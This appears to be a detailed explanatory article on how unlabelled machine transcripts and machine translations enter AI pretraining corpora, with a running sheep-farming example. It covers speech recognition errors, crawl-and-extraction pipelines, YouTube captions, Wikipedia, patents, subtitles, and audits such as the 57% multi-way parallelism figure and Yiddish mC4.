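# Unlabelled machine transcripts and translations in AI training data

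## Machine transcripts, machine translations and how training corpora are built

Unlabelled machine transcripts and translations are texts that software produced and someone published without saying so. Examples include automatic captions pasted under a video and the Finnish version of an English product page, if a program translated it. Language models take in such text because they learn from the web. A model's pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which it first learns, can run to trillions of words, and web archives are the dominant source at that scale, according to *CORTEX*, a proposal for organising such corpora (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Free machine translation has been online since late 1997, as Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) note in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, so the archives hold almost three decades of it.

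In an invented example, an agricultural adviser gives a talk in English to a group of sheep farmers. She warns them, "You can't put the ewes back on that field for fifteen days." The farmers' association uploads the recording to a video site, which captions it automatically. The association copies the captions onto its own website and adds the small print "Captions generated automatically". A plug-in then translates the page into Spanish, Icelandic and ten other languages and publishes each version at its own address, without the small print. Months later, a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, collects all thirteen pages.

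### From speech to text

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text, and a machine transcript is any transcript, caption or subtitle whose words were generated by ASR. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a well-known ASR system from OpenAI. Whisper cuts the audio into 30-second pieces and converts each into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is over time. The network's encoder condenses the spectrogram into numbers, and its decoder uses those numbers and the text so far to produce the transcript one word or part of a word at a time.

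That second dependence explains one kind of error. When the audio doesn't make the words clear, the decoder still produces fluent text. Early Whisper models tended to add speakers' names that were plausible but almost always wrong. Many of the training transcripts include the speaker's name, but half a minute of audio rarely reveals it. Radford and colleagues fixed the problem by briefly fine-tuning the models on transcripts without names.

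Newer systems attach the audio encoder to a general language model. The system described in Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) can also "polish" a transcript on request, removing fillers and repetitions and resolving corrections that speakers make mid-sentence. If the adviser had said "ten, no, sorry, fifteen days", the polished transcript would contain only "fifteen days". A recent machine transcript can therefore read like edited prose.

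The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words the system wrongly substituted, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a correct reference transcript. The adviser's warning has twelve words.

| Version | Text | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | You can't put the ewes back on that field for fifteen days | | |
| Captions A | You can put the ewes back on that field for fifty days | two substitutions | 2/12, or 17% |
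| Captions B | You can't put ewes back on the field for fifteen days | one omission, one substitution | 2/12, or 17% |

Captions A get the same score as captions B, even though A reverse the advice and B lose nothing that matters to a farmer. Suppose the association's page uses captions A.

Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues' *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) is a running comparison of 86 systems. In March 2026 the best system averaged a WER of 5.42% on English clips of up to 30 seconds. On longer recordings, such as interviews and company earnings calls, the best average was 7.32%, which is about 370 errors in a 5,000-word talk. The leaderboard's software removes punctuation, capitals and filler words before it counts errors, so the figures exclude mistakes in any of these.

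### From one language to another

Machine translation (MT) is text translated by a dedicated system or a general language model. A dedicated system works much like Whisper but takes a sentence instead of audio: an encoder condenses the source sentence and a decoder writes the target sentence piece by piece. A general model translates when instructed to. The strongest set-ups make several attempts. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft a translation and refine it repeatedly, kept every version, and then had language models compare the versions in pairs and vote for a winner.

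Machine translations can be very good. *REBEAL* (2026), which draws on human quality ratings from WMT, the field's annual conference and contest, reports that human reference translations no longer rank highest. But a web archive is a poor guide to the current state of the art, because site owners have added translations over many years using whatever system was available. Thompson and colleagues expect many of these translations to be very poor by modern standards.

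Quality in this sense also covers only the step from one text to the other. The plug-in on the association's site translates captions A without access to the recording, so it can't check the statement that the ewes may go back for fifty days. A better plug-in would only translate that statement more faithfully for Spanish farmers.

Even accurate translations tend to differ from text first written in the language, and the features that set them apart are called translationese. If the adviser says "at the end of the day, it's your flock" and the plug-in writes *al final del día*, Spanish readers will understand, but a Spanish speaker starting from scratch would more likely have written *a fin de cuentas*. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, traces the term "translationese" to Gellerstam's 1986 work on human translations, which tend to be simpler, more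 explicit and more conventional than original writing. So translationese alone does not prove that a machine was involved. Older MT systems often followed the source sentence closely. Language models do so less, but *Lost in Literalism* (2025) finds that a natural style remains a significant challenge for them.

### How this text differs from chatbot prose

The content of the association's page comes from the adviser, who knows the field and the treatment. Software chose only the wording, whereas a chatbot writing an article about grazing supplies the content as well. Some corpus builders look for transcripts because speech contains material that nobody ever wrote down. A blanket rule against "AI text" is a poor fit here because removing the page also removes the adviser's knowledge.

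Machine transcripts and translations also go wrong differently from chatbots, whose typical error is a false statement. They misrepresent a source that readers of the corpus don't have. If a transcript wrongly reads "You can put the ewes back on that field for fifty days", the sentence is still good English, though a vet might object to the advice. But no reader could correct a garbled anecdote about the adviser's grandfather, because only the recording shows what she said.

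The two kinds of text are becoming less distinct, because language models now do much of the transcribing and translating and can add content of their own. The Qwen-Audio developers had a language model rewrite existing transcripts as training examples for polishing. They then filtered out rewrites that had lost meaning or contained "unsupported insertions", which was possible because they still had the originals.

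### From web page to corpus record

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes three kinds of file. WARC files hold the page as the crawler received it, with its technical headers. WAT files hold metadata, such as response headers and links. WET files hold only the plain text of the page body.

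Some information about how the text was produced is lost before the crawler arrives. The video site's operator knew which ASR system it used, and the plug-in's operator knew that every word of the Spanish page was machine output, but neither fact is on the page. The only remaining clues are the small print on the English page and whatever is in the HTML code, such as a "lang" attribute that gives the page's language. That attribute is missing on some sites and wrong on others, according to the GDELT Project's *Global Embedded Metadata Graph (GEMG) Adds HTML LANG Attribute*, and the value "es" identifies the language as Spanish whether a person or a machine produced the text. The example has no provenance mark, meaning a machine-readable sign of how a text was produced, such as a metadata field or a watermark (a statistical pattern that the generating software puts into the wording).

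Text extraction comes next and removes most of the remaining evidence. An extractor converts HTML into plain text and is meant to keep the main content while dropping menus, footers and other boilerplate. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, describe how one popular tool, jusText, splits a page into blocks and assesses each by its length, link density and share of very common words. Such rules are likely to discard a single line of small print under a video. The choice of extractor also strongly affects which pages survive. When Li and colleagues ran three extractors over the same pages and then applied the same filters, 61% of the pages that survived did so under only one of the three.

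Metadata is even less likely than small print to survive extraction. Gan and colleagues compared four well-known pipelines, those behind FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC, and found that none of them extracts page metadata. All four would lose a provenance mark in the HTML because their builders did not set them up to keep it. Keeping metadata is technically possible. Gan and colleagues run a second extractor to recover publication dates, and *PACE* (2026) describes a system that learns separate extraction settings for each publisher and can keep structured metadata.

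A classifier then assigns each document a language. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, used one that covers 1,880 languages, and they discarded documents whose confidence score fell below a threshold set for each language. The Spanish page is classified as Spanish and kept. More importantly, the sorting separates the thirteen pages by language, and since Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates only within a language, no later step compares them. Thirteen versions of one talk are a strong hint that software translated most of them, but that hint is lost when the pages are separated.

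MinHash is the standard method for deduplication at scale, according to *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese. The *FineWeb Datasheet*, which documents an English corpus from the company Hugging Face, describes the procedure. Software breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words, reduces the set of runs to 112 numbers, and divides the numbers into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. If *s* is the proportion of runs that the two documents share, the chance that they count as duplicates is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% when *s* is 0.75 and 98.8% when *s* is 0.85.

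If a farming blog copies the talk's English page a year later and leaves out the small print, the two copies will almost certainly match, and the pipeline will keep only one. The pipeline described in *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open language model, keeps the most recently crawled document in each cluster, which here would be the blog's. If the adviser has also published her own careful transcript, and the captions differ from it in one word out of ten, at random places, the two share only about 42% of their five-word runs. The formula then puts the chance of a match near 1.3%, so both will almost certainly stay in the corpus, with nothing to show that hers is the accurate one.

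Filtering removes documents that look poor. Typical rules measure word repetition, average word length, or the share of lines ending in punctuation. Raw captions without full stops may fail such a test, whereas polished captions and fluent translations pass. In *Olmo 3*, filtering reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. These steps remove documents for how they look or for repeating others, so a page's survival is weak evidence of who or what worded it.

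Each record in FineWeb has nine fields: the text, an identifier, the name of the crawl, the web address, the crawl date, the path to the original WARC file, the language, the language classifier's confidence and the length in tokens (words or pieces of words). No field records how the text was produced. A corpus builder can use the path to find the archived page, but would need some reason to pick that page out of billions.

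Human inspection is of limited help in identifying machine-translated text. For *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), native or fluent speakers inspected samples from the multilingual corpus and marked "unnatural" documents, a category that included very obvious machine translation, keyword lists and boilerplate. Of two people who inspected the Czech sample, one marked 34% of the texts and the other 1%.

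### Recorded, de-labelled and never-labelled text

Discussions of machine text in training data often run together three situations that leave a corpus builder with very different options.

In the first, a developer makes the text deliberately and keeps a record. A pseudo-label is a machine-generated transcript or translation made to train another model. The Qwen-Audio developers used several ASR systems, including Whisper, to label speech for training. At a later stage they ran another recogniser over the speech data and removed samples whose error rate exceeded 0.3. Text corpora also contain documented machine output. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, documents its use of Whisper on 1.1 million YouTube videos. Oepen and colleagues machine-translated English web text into 36 languages and published the result in a collection of synthetic corpora. Anyone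 working with such data can leave it out, give it less weight, or redo it with a better system.

However, a record may cover only the last step. FineTranslations, the dataset that Kunz used, consists of FineWeb2 pages that a Google model translated into English. Its users know about that translation, but not how many of the foreign-language pages were already machine translations, some perhaps from English.

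Text with a recorded origin becomes de-labelled when somebody passes it on without that record. If a second team merged the Maltese part of Oepen and colleagues' translations with Maltese pages from a crawl and kept only the text, the merged file would not show which source each passage came from. The original record would still exist, and someone could restore the labels by searching the published translations for matching passages.

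Machine-produced text that was never labelled as such has no public record to restore. The web translations that Thompson and colleagues studied were never labelled, so the researchers had to infer from the texts themselves that machines had produced them.

The adviser's talk falls into two of these situations. Her English captions are de-labelled, but a builder who follows the file path back to the archive will find the small print. The Spanish page never had any small print, so the only evidence of machine translation is its wording and the existence of twelve other versions, which the pipeline has filed under other languages.

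## How unlabelled machine transcripts and translations get into corpora

The farmers' association labelled its English captions in small print, which an extractor then dropped. Much other text loses its label before any crawler collects it. The step at which the label is lost varies among captions, transcripts, translated websites, Wikipedia, patents, film subtitles and synthetic datasets, and it largely determines what an auditor can find out later.

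### Video captions

YouTube generates captions for many uploaded videos and labels them as machine-generated. Google's *Captions*, the developer documentation for YouTube's caption data, describes a field called trackKind. Its value is "ASR" for a track generated by speech recognition, "forced" for one that plays when the viewer has chosen no other, and "standard", the default, for a regular track. An uploader can add a stenographer's transcript or the raw output of Whisper, and no documented field would distinguish them. Another field records whether YouTube timed an uploaded text to match the audio, but not where the text came from.

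YouTube's own captions can lose their label too. To correct them, an uploader selects "Duplicate and edit", and YouTube saves the revised text as a new track, according to Google's *Edit or remove captions*. A captioning guide from Montgomery College shows the two resulting tracks, named "English (Automatic)" and "English". Suppose someone at the farmers' association corrects the spelling of the adviser's surname and clicks "Publish". Software still produced the other five thousand words in the new "English" track, including "fifty days". Anyone who prefers human captions to automatic ones will download that track.

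The origin of translated captions is even easier to lose. A developer who downloads a caption track can add a language code to the request and get the captions in that language. Only the request shows that YouTube translated them, and the developer doesn't have to save it with the file.

In *YODAS*, Li, Takamichi and colleagues (2024) present a collection of YouTube speech for training ASR systems. They kept YouTube's distinction between manual and automatic captions by putting them in separate subsets, with about four hours of automatic captions for each manual hour. They describe the manual subset cautiously, as user-uploaded subtitles that are "(possibly) manually generated".

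Their choice of tracks also affected how many translations got in. If a video had manual tracks in several languages, they downloaded none, because they couldn't tell which matched the speech. That probably kept out a lot of translated captions. But if a video had a single manual track, they assumed it was in the language of the speech. A Spanish talk with only English subtitles would enter the dataset as English speech, unless a later check of the text against the audio caught it.

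Raw automatic captions have a recognisable format. YouTube splits speech into short chunks, which in YODAS average 33.5 characters and never exceed 44, while manual captions average 58.2 characters and run to 588. The automatic sample that Li, Takamichi and colleagues print also has no full stops or capitals. Both clues soon disappear in a text corpus, because joining the lines and restoring the punctuation, which software does well, removes them.

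### Transcripts published as text

A speech dataset comes with its audio, so a suspicious user can listen. Builders of text corpora keep only the words.

*The Common Pile v0.1* contains Whisper transcripts, rather than existing captions, for more than 470,000 hours of YouTube lectures, reviews, speeches and vlogs. The videos come from more than 2,000 channels picked by hand, because many uploaders attach open licences to material they don't own. A single sentence in the documentation labels every transcript in the collection, which works as long as nobody mixes the collection with other data.

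YouTube-Commons contains transcripts of videos whose uploaders allowed reuse with credit. Oumi, a platform for training models, offers it in its code library as a ready-made pretraining dataset. According to the library's description, the dataset has 22.7 million "original and automatically translated" transcripts from 3.2 million videos. If each video has one original transcript, about 19.6 million of the transcripts, or 86%, are machine translations.

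Users can separate those out. According to Princeton University's catalogue entry, each transcript comes with the video's ID, title, channel and date, as well as its original language and the language of the translation. But these fields don't distinguish originals typed by a person from those produced by an ASR system. To find out, an auditor has to look up the video on YouTube by its ID, and will then encounter the "standard" tracks described above.

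YouTube-Commons is one of the collections in *Common Corpus* (2025), a very large set of openly licensed text. Each document there has an identifier, a collection name, a licence, a date where known, and a language that software detected from the text. The software would label a German translation of an English talk as German, which doesn't identify it as a translation. The collection name is a clue that the text may be a machine transcript or translation, and the identifier often links to the original resource. A builder who filters *Common Corpus* by language and keeps only the text discards both the collection name and the identifier.

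Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* how they collected openly licensed text for a Dutch language model. They wanted a wider variety of authors than government documents and old newspapers provide, so they took the English and Spanish transcripts from YouTube-Commons, except those that already had a Dutch version. They removed duplicates and, as far as they could, markers such as "[laughter]" and "[music]". They then translated the rest into Dutch with MADLAD-400, an open machine translation model. This produced 6.2 billion tokens, or 17% of the Dutch text in the corpus.

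They also allowed synthetic text if it translated or reworded a traceable source, but excluded text that a language model composes from a prompt, because nobody can trace where its facts came from. This rule makes sense for the translation step. It is weaker for transcripts, because the traceable source is itself a transcript that may contain speech recognition errors.

The name of the translated collection ends in "Synth", so nobody who uses the corpus as published will mistake it for original Dutch. But the suffix, like the record for FineTranslations, discloses only the last step, the translation. If the adviser's talk had been translated from the faulty captions, Dutch readers would learn that ewes may return to the field for *vijftig dagen* (fifty days), and they would suspect the translator because of the label, although the speech recogniser made the mistake. Removing markers such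 as "[music]" makes the earlier transcription harder to notice, since they are a good hint that a text began as captions.

Commercial developers say much less about their data. In April 2024 the New York Times, in *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I.*, cited people with knowledge of the work in reporting that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube video and had trained GPT-4 on the text. OpenAI has never published a breakdown of GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't check the figure or tell whether OpenAI marked the transcripts internally. The report is unconfirmed but plausible, given that open projects have since done the same thing on a similar scale.

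### Automatically translated websites

Here the site's owner orders the translation and a plug-in or translation service produces it. Some tools translate the page inside the reader's browser, so a crawler that only downloads the page, as Common Crawl's does, doesn't collect the translation. Other tools, like the one on the farmers' site, store each translation on the server at its own address so that search engines can list it. Crawlers collect these pages like any others. Most of the pages, like the Spanish page of the adviser's talk, were never labelled as machine translations.

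Such pages exist in large part because they make money. Thompson and colleagues concluded that much of the text they found in many languages at once had started as low-quality English content, probably produced to earn advertising revenue. Each visit to a listicle earns a fraction of a cent, which is too little to justify paying professionals to translate it into thirty languages. A large number of languages on a site therefore suggests machine translation, but doesn't prove it. The Jehovah's Witnesses use human translators to publish in hundreds of languages, which is why researchers have used their site as parallel data (sentences paired with their translations).

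The archived HTML often holds better clues than the text, but text extraction deletes them. Many multilingual sites include links that point search engines to their other language versions, which an auditor could use to reassemble the thirteen versions of the adviser's talk. The page's code may also name the translation plug-in, whose settings or price list will show whether it translates automatically. When somebody copies text from a browser's translated view into a web page, Google Translate's formatting tags sometimes come with it.

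### Wikipedia

Volunteers translate many Wikipedia articles from one language edition to another, often starting from a machine translation. Corpus builders have long treated Wikipedia as the clean part of their data, and some judge other pages against it.

Wikipedia's built-in translation tool, Content Translation, publishes the original paragraph, the initial machine translation and the user's changes, according to a task description by developers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. Anyone can download these and work out how much of the machine's wording survived. *OPUS Wikimedia Parallel Corpus* (Tiedemann, 2024) repackages the translations as parallel data. But a pretraining corpus normally contains only the finished article. To find out whether that article began as a machine translation, an auditor has to match it to the tool's records, and few corpus builders have a reason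 to try.

Text that an editor pastes in from elsewhere has no such record. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate articles using chatbots. According to one of its job advertisements, translators would earn $397 a month for up to 40 hours of work a week and were expected to produce 5 to 20 articles a week. The advertisement gave the total so far as more than 1,500 articles.

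Wikipedia editors found that some of these translations contained material that wasn't in the originals. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye, a French noble family, cited a specific page of a book for the family's origin, but Ilyas Lebleu, an editor, checked the page and found that it doesn't mention the family. Other articles had swapped sources or gained unsourced sentences, and one on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs whose sources were about something else. Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list rather than hand-picking them, but a handful of articles is too few to estimate an error rate.

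A dedicated machine translation system may garble a citation, but a chatbot can add a new one that looks as scholarly as the rest of the article.

The editors let the association's work continue, but decided that a translator who receives four warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked the next time it happens. Other editors may then delete that person's contributions unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for them. The association's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that errors occur, that there is no fixed quota, and that translators must now run each finished draft through a second language model to look for discrepancies, in addition to human review. A corpus built from an older copy of Wikipedia will still contain text that editors have since deleted.

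Small Wikipedia editions have fewer people to do such checking. Jacob Judah's September 2025 report for MIT Technology Review, *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, opens with the Greenlandic edition. Kenneth Wehr, who took over running it, found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of its articles, and that more and more of them were pasting in machine translations. One article gave the population of Canada as 41. Wehr deleted most of the edition and eventually asked for it to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee approved the request.

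Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions told Judah that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. These figures are the impressions of people who know their editions well, not counts from a random sample. They could easily be off by ten or twenty points, but the proportion would still be substantial. For Inuktitut, a Canadian relative of Greenlandic, the magazine did its own audit and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-translated text. Wikipedia may be a large share of what a model learns from in a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text to train on.

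Standard cleaning doesn't solve this. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2026) applied filters that corpus builders normally use only on messy web pages to every non-English edition. Removing characters from the wrong script, exact duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated 29.36% of the documents and 11.68% of the characters. Bots and templates had produced most of the removed material. The Cebuano edition, which bots largely wrote, lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its articles to the exact-duplicate filter alone, and many of those were a single word meaning "Reference".

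The 29% figure does not measure the share of machine translation, because a machine-translated article that is fluent and unlike its neighbours passes all three filters. The script filter catches some botched translations. In the Assamese edition, for instance, the article on Alexander Fleming was mostly copied from the English one, which Tatariya and colleagues connect with translation tools that can leave whole sections untranslated. The filter caught the English text because Assamese has its own script. It would miss English text in an edition that uses the Latin alphabet, such as the Greenlandic one.

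Their results also give reason not to dismiss small editions. They sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text survived, and 113 of the languages with the fewest resources were in the top tier. They take this as a sign of dedicated moderators. That seems right for templates and duplicates, but an edition with few of either can still consist largely of translations that no speaker has read.

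### Patents

The best-known early case is in C4, an English corpus that Google researchers built from Common Crawl in 2019. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that Google Patents contributed more text to C4 than any other website. Google Patents uses machine translation to translate foreign patents into English. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from patent offices that require applications in a language other than English, so much of the English text of these patents is presumably machine translation from systems several generations old.

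This case is easier to repair than most. The address of a Google Patents page contains the patent's number, which begins with a country code such as JP or CN, and then the page's language. C4 keeps web addresses, so a builder can find nearly all the suspect documents with a text search, without judging the prose. A few will be false alarms, because some applicants and patent offices supply their own English versions. The problem went unreported until an outside team looked, two years after the corpus appeared, which suggests that builders seldom run even simple checks on text that looks respectable.

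### Film and television subtitles

OpenSubtitles is a website where volunteers share subtitle files, which researchers have made into one of the largest sources of parallel data. The site's database has a flag for machine-translated subtitles, but like YouTube's "standard" label, the flag depends on uploaders being honest. Someone who has run an English file through a free translation engine may want to present the translation as their own.

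The flags haven't kept the research corpus clean. Lison and Doğruöz (2018), in *Detecting Machine-translated Subtitles in Large Parallel Corpora*, reported that a substantial number of the subtitles came from online translation engines. They trained a classifier to find these subtitles from features of the text and its metadata, which they probably wouldn't have needed to do if the research files had included a dependable flag. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 means finding every machine translation with no false alarms, so it doesn't replace a dependable flag. The research files keep the numbers that identify the film and the subtitle, which an auditor can use to look up the current entry on the site.

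Subtitles pose a further problem for such lookups. Human subtitlers shorten dialogue to fit the screen, and amateurs often translate from an English file without watching the film. Both habits produce odd, clipped wording that readers tend to mistake for machine output.

### Openly labelled translations

FineTranslations, published in 2026, puts each English translation beside the foreign-language web page it came from. Its label, like those on the *GPT-NL* transcripts and on Oepen and colleagues' translations, is attached to the dataset, the collection or the neighbouring column, not to the passage itself. Anyone who exports only the English column and merges it with ordinary web pages loses the label. An extra column for the label would prevent this, but people leave such columns out because training software uses only the text.

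If the merged file keeps web addresses, the label is fairly easy to restore. For example, an English text whose address leads to a Finnish page is almost certainly a translation. Without addresses, the only method left is to search for matching passages, which stops working once somebody has paraphrased the text or translated it again.

### What an auditor can still recover

An auditor can sensibly start by using software to search web addresses and collection names in bulk, then check archived pages and platform records for only a sample of the corpus.

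Dates help slightly in judging whether a person typed a transcript. A full transcript that appeared online before OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 is more likely to have been typed by a person than one from last year, though YouTube was captioning videos automatically long before that. The date on a YouTube caption track is the date of its last update, so correcting a comma can make an old transcript look new. If a video is deleted, its caption records are lost too.

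| Source of the text | What an auditor can still recover | What usually stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Video captions | Video address, track type, date of last update, line lengths in raw files | How the uploader made a "standard" track |
| Transcripts in text corpora | Collection name, video ID, channel, date, original and translated language | Whether a person or an ASR system produced the original |
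| Translated websites | Language code in the address, crawl date, site template, plug-in name and links to other versions in the archived HTML | Whether anyone corrected the translation |
| Wikipedia | Article title, edit history, the machine's draft if the editor used Content Translation | Whether pasted text came from a chatbot |
| Patents | Country code and page language in the address | Whether the applicant supplied the English |
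| Subtitle archives | Film and subtitle numbers, upload date, the site's flag | Machine translations that nobody flagged |
| Labelled synthetic datasets | Dataset name, web address, matches with the published version | Whether the source text was already machine output |

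## Measuring how much of a corpus is machine-translated or machine-transcribed

Estimates of machine text are hard to compare because different methods count different things, as the thirteen pages from the adviser's talk show. Counting sentences that have a counterpart in another language will cover all thirteen pages, including the English one. Searching web addresses for language codes will find the twelve translations but miss the English captions. A classifier based on wording will probably flag some of the translations. A tally of caption hours will include the talk once but none of the translations.

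Researchers have tried all of these methods on corpora of different ages, counting sentences, documents or hours of speech. Journalists often quote the best-known figure, 57%, with the wrong denominator.

### Sentences that appear in many languages

Thompson and colleagues measured multi-way parallelism, the number of languages in which the same sentence appears on the web. According to VICE's *A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine*, they studied this because coworkers who were native speakers of low-resource languages had noticed that much of the web in those languages looked machine-translated.

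Their raw material was ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs in 90 languages. Its builders extracted the pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020. They used LASER, a model that converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar lists whatever their language. Each pair has a margin score, which measures how much closer the two sentences are to each other than to their other near neighbours.

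Thompson and colleagues merged these pairs into groups, starting with the highest margin scores. If neither sentence in a pair was in a group yet, the pair started a new one. If only one was, the other joined its group. If both were already in groups, nothing changed. For example, if the first pair is the English sentence about the ewes and its Spanish translation, they start a group. A later English–Icelandic pair adds the Icelandic version, and a Spanish–Icelandic pair after that adds nothing.

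Each sentence can enter only once, so the merging reduced 21.7 billion sentences to 7.9 billion. Many groups still held several versions of a sentence in one language, differing mostly in punctuation or capitalization. Keeping only one version per language in each group left 6.4 billion sentences in 2.2 billion groups.

| Languages in the group | Share of the 2.2 billion groups | Share of the 6.4 billion sentences |
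|---|---|---|
| Two | 62.5% | 42.9% |
| Three or four | 26.2% | 29.7% |
| Five to seven | 8.1% | 15.7% |
| Eight or more | 3.2% | 11.7% |

The last three rows of the final column add up to 57.1%. Small languages have much more of this text. Average parallelism is 4.0 in the ten languages with the most data and 8.6 in the ten with the least.

Thompson and colleagues also estimated translation quality, because a large group doesn't prove that a machine did the translating. They used CometQE, a model trained to predict how human raters would score a translation. For each of eight translation directions among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, they scored a million sentence pairs at each group size. The average score fell from 74.5 for two-language groups to 68.3 for groups of eight or more. Scores fell in all eight directions, and for both short and long sentences.

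Part of that drop could come from the way the groups grew. A German and a French sentence in a large group may never have been paired in ccMatrix, because each may have joined through a different third language, and small shifts in meaning add up along the chain. But software probably did produce most of the large groups, because there is other evidence of machine translation. The developers of ParaCrawl, another collection of parallel data, told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for detecting common translation plug-ins removed most of the data they had collected in low-resource languages that popular translation systems support.

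The quality test will work less well on newer pages because it relies on machine translations being worse than human ones. That was a safe assumption for pages Common Crawl collected before 2020, but it no longer is.

The large groups also differ in content. English sentences average 104 characters in two-language groups and 60 in groups of eight or more, and GPT-2, an early language model, predicts a sentence more easily the more languages it appears in. When professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences into 20 topics, "conversation and opinion" made up 22.5% of the two-language sentences and 40.1% of those in eight or more languages, while business and finance fell from 10.6% to 6.6%.

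Thompson and colleagues then searched the web for 100 of the highly parallel opinion sentences. Most came from articles that take no expertise to write, such as how to be taken more seriously at work or six tips for new boat owners. The English showed no signs of translation, so they concluded that such articles start in English. A model that learns a small language from web text will therefore be trained on many translations of English advice articles.

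Some sentences in large groups may not be machine-translated. Religion's share also rose, from 3.4% to 5.4%, and churches often employ human translators. ccMatrix also matches sentences without checking whether their pages are related. People write "Thank you for your help" independently in dozens of languages, so some of the short, predictable sentences in these groups may not be translations at all.

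### What the 57% is a percentage of

The 57.1% is a share of the sentences in translation groups, and most sentences on the web are in no such group. Only 9.4% of unique English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a match in any other language. Digital Trends' *57% of the internet may already be AI sludge* misreported the figure as a share of all online content, and VICE wrongly reported that over half of the sentences on the web had been translated into two or more languages.

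The snapshots behind ccMatrix contained 71 billion unique sentences. About 11% of them (7.9 billion) had a match, and roughly 5% or 6% were found in three or more languages.

Even those smaller figures include text that was not machine-translated. Each group normally includes an original, and most of the matched English sentences are probably originals. Human translators produced some of the rest. None of the text is chatbot prose, since the last snapshot is from February 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

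The count also has errors in both directions. It misses a translation if Common Crawl never collected the original, and LASER finds fewer matches in low-resource languages. But Common Crawl discovers pages by following links, and multilingual sites link their versions to one another, so it may collect more translations than a random sample of the web would contain. LASER also gives machine translations higher similarity scores than human ones, by 2.8 points on average, which makes them easier to match. The count includes each unique sentence only once, regardless of how many pages it appears on.

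Thompson and colleagues also make a more serious claim, that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages. They argue that many sentences in these languages have a match in another language, that most of the matches are in groups of three or more languages, and that software produced most of the large groups. The first step requires the total number of sentences in each language, which they had for only 54 of their 90 languages. For the 36 smallest, the claim is an extrapolation. It is reasonable because parallelism rises as languages get smaller, but nobody can calculate a percentage for these languages without the totals.

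When Thompson and colleagues published the final version in August 2024, they knew of no newer public corpus that would allow the same analysis. No one seems to have repeated it on later crawls yet. The true shares have probably risen since 2020, because translation has become cheaper and more sites have added it. Newer estimates use other methods.

### Web addresses: the Yiddish pages of mC4

The most detailed recent audit covers only Yiddish. While looking for data to train the Yiddish language model presented in *MAMELOSHNLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a 101-language corpus drawn from Common Crawl that is at least five years old. The Yiddish part has 143,708 pages from 7,621 domains.

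They looked mainly at web addresses. A site with automatic translations usually puts a language code in the address of each version, as a prefix, a folder name or a setting at the end. They treated "yi", the code for Yiddish, in one of these places as the first sign of machine translation, but genuine bilingual publishers use such codes too. The *Forward*, an American Jewish newspaper, has a separate prefix for its Yiddish edition.

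The researchers looked up each domain in a Common Crawl index from the same period and counted its language editions. In samples of 50 domains, the suspected translation sites averaged 25 editions and the native Yiddish sites fewer than one, presumably because many native sites use no language codes. The researchers also inspected several hundred domains by hand. Most of the suspected sites were content farms, which publish cheaply produced articles in bulk, or were about gambling, games or sex. Most native Yiddish speakers live in Hasidic and other strictly Orthodox communities, which are unlikely to run a public casino site in Yiddish.

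A separate classifier identified pages in Hebrew, which shares its script with Yiddish.

| Category | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Suspected machine translation | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew mistaken for Yiddish | 31,485 | 21.9% |
| Other | 8,871 | 6.2% |

Katz and colleagues call both the 42.2% and the 29.8% lower bounds, because the "other" pages include short fragments, multilingual templates and small Yiddish sites that they hadn't catalogued. If all of those pages were machine translations, the 29.8% would rise to 36%, so the true figure is probably between 30% and 36% if the rest of the sorting is right. At least 38% of the non-Hebrew pages are suspected machine translations. Removing only the Hebrew pages would therefore make the corpus look cleaner while raising its proportion of machine translation.

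Vocabulary gives some independent support. Yiddish has many words of Hebrew and Aramaic origin, which made up 10.2% of content words on pages from known Yiddish sources and 3.6% on the suspected pages. Translation systems tend to choose Germanic or international words instead. But the pages also differ in topic, and a forum for Orthodox readers would use more Hebrew words than a gambling site even if people had written both.

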